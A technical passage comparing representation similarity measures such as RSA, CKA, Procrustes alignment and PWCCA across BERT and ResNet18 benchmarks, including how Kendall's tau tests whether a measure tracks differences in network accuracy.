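The first two tests use networks that differ only in their random seeds. The benchmark computed RSA with correlation distance within each network and Spearman's correlation between the matrices, so it doesn't show how RSA would have performed with Kendall's tau. The table gives results for BERT on sentences from film reviews and for ResNet18 on photographs. The accuracy, output and layer rows are Spearman correlations, where positive values are in the expected direction. The other rows measure how well a score separates the groups of networks, where 1 is perfect separation.

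| Test | RSA, BERT | CKA, BERT | Jaccard, BERT | RSA, ResNet18 | CKA, ResNet18 | Jaccard, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.23 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| Outputs | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
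| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

RSA scored highest of all 24 measures for augmentation in ResNet18 and tied for highest for layer order. It did poorly at tracking the small differences in accuracy between copies of BERT or ResNet18. On graphs, Klabunde and colleagues recommend it for tracking differences in outputs, but overall it did not stand out.

No measure did best in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while the rarely used Jaccard similarity ranked first for images. Two versions of Procrustes alignment got quite different results, even though they differ only in whether a preprocessing step equalises the overall size of the representations.

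Small differences in the first two rows deserve little weight because the pairs are not independent. Ten copies of a network give 45 pairs, but each copy appears in nine of them. The same dependence invalidates textbook p-values for dissimilarity matrices. The benchmark also uses only the last hidden layer, except in the layer test.

In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) extended the benchmark with measures that combine several layers. These measures convert each layer's similarity matrix into probabilities of stepping from one item to another, then multiply the matrices. Two items are strongly connected in the result if steps through successive layers lead from one to the other. Applying CKA to the combined matrices raised the accuracy score for BERT from −0.06 to 0.43, the highest of any measure. Results on graphs were mixed. The best choice of layers also differed between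 tests, so a user who doesn't know the right answer in advance may not get the same benefit.

RSA has a clearer advantage when measures are judged by how well they separate families of vision networks. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, compared four measures on 35 networks that differ in architecture and training. They divided the gap between the average similarity within and between families by the typical spread of the scores. RSA with Spearman's correlation scored 3.95, a measure that matches individual units 3.59, Procrustes alignment 3.03 and linear regression from one network to another 2.02. Regression probably scored low because it can stretch and mix features until networks from different families look alike. The test assumes that different families should have different representations, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may converge on similar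 ones.

### Kendall's tau as a test of the measures

In work on similarity measures, tau has a second use. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used it to check whether a measure tracks differences in behaviour:

1. Collect representations that differ in some way, such as the random seed or the layer.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy as the reference.
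3. For each representation, compute its dissimilarity to the reference and the absolute difference in accuracy.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists.

They report both Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. They tested CKA, Procrustes alignment and projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), but not RSA. PWCCA finds directions in two layers along which their activations correlate. The table shows rho for BERT models, with tau in brackets. In the first two rows, accuracy is that of a linear probe for sentiment. In the other rows, it is the whole network's accuracy on sentences unlike its training data.

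| What varies | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | 0.89 (0.71) | 0.91 (0.73) | 0.83 (0.64) |
| Seed and deleted components | 0.86 (0.68) | 0.75 (0.56) | 0.87 (0.69) |
| Fine-tuning seed, misleading word overlap | 0.55 (0.40) | 0.46 (0.33) | 0.57 (0.41) |
| All seeds, antonyms | 0.24 (0.18) | 0.23 (0.16) | 0.20 (0.15) |
| All seeds, numbers | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.12 (0.08) | 0.03 (0.02) |

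CKA did worst when the researchers deleted principal components, starting with the smallest. In BERT's last layer, they had to delete 97% of the components before CKA showed a larger change than it did between two models that differed only in random seed. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%).

CKA weights each component by the square of its variance. Suppose a layer has one component with variance 100 and a hundred with variance 1. Deleting the hundred small components removes half the total variance, but CKA between the original and the reduced layer is still 0.995. If there are many items and their activations are normally distributed, RSA with Pearson correlation and squared Euclidean distances would give about the same score.

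PWCCA has the opposite weakness. It found the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds less similar than any two layers it compared with the seventh within one model. Procrustes alignment was the most consistent, but no measure did well on the last two rows. Khandait and Gerken later raised rho for antonyms to 0.41 and tau to 0.29 by combining layers. (Their table appears to have the headings for the two statistics the wrong way round, judging by the scores it repeats from Ding and colleagues.)

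In RSA, tau shows how similarly two systems rank pairs of items by dissimilarity. Here it compares networks and shows how closely a similarity measure tracks differences in behaviour. CKA's tau of 0.73 in the first row means that, in about 87% of comparisons between two representations, the one less similar to the reference also differs more from it in accuracy.

A study could use Kendall's tau both to compare dissimilarity matrices and to test whether networks with less similar matrices also differ more in behaviour. Suppose a reference network's matrix has a tau of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 with the matrices of three copies, whose accuracy differs from the reference's by 1, 4 and 9 percentage points. The matrices are all nearly alike, yet the tau between matrix dissimilarity and accuracy difference is 1, because the less similar copies differ more in accuracy. If the accuracy differences were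 9, 4 and 1 points instead, this second tau would be −1 with the same matrices. Adding items would make the matrix comparisons more precise, but testing whether the relation to behaviour is reliable would require more networks.

### Which measure suits which question

A similarity measure should be sensitive only to the differences that matter to the question. RSA with rho-a or tau-a fits best for comparing a network with human ratings, because these coefficients use only the rank order of the distances, and the sizes of the distances need not correspond. CKA would also depend on the spacing of the rating scale, which may not be meaningful.

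When comparing two networks, the analyst has activations for both, and the relative sizes of the distances may matter. CKA and RSA with Pearson correlation can both use these relative sizes. If the layers have more units than there are items, the analyst should correct CKA for its chance level. Neither measure detects changes well in components that explain little variance. Procrustes alignment is more sensitive to these changes because it depends less on how much variance each component explains.

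PWCCA is useful for finding which information two layers share, regardless of how strongly each represents it, because rescaling or mixing the units doesn't change the correlations it finds. This flexibility in combining units also makes it useless when there are too few items. Ding and colleagues could not compute it for their image networks, which had more units than items.

A neighbour measure is the most direct choice for predicting which items a search system will return as most similar, because only the closest items matter. It is a bad test of whether a network separates warm colours from cool ones, since two networks can agree on every colour's nearest neighbours but place the groups differently. Topological RSA suits questions about how neighbourhoods connect, such as whether hues form a closed loop.

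None of these properties guarantees that a measure tracks behaviour. To support a claim that similar representations lead to similar accuracy, the analyst needs to check that the measure tracks accuracy across networks that differ in it, with a test like the one by Ding and colleagues.
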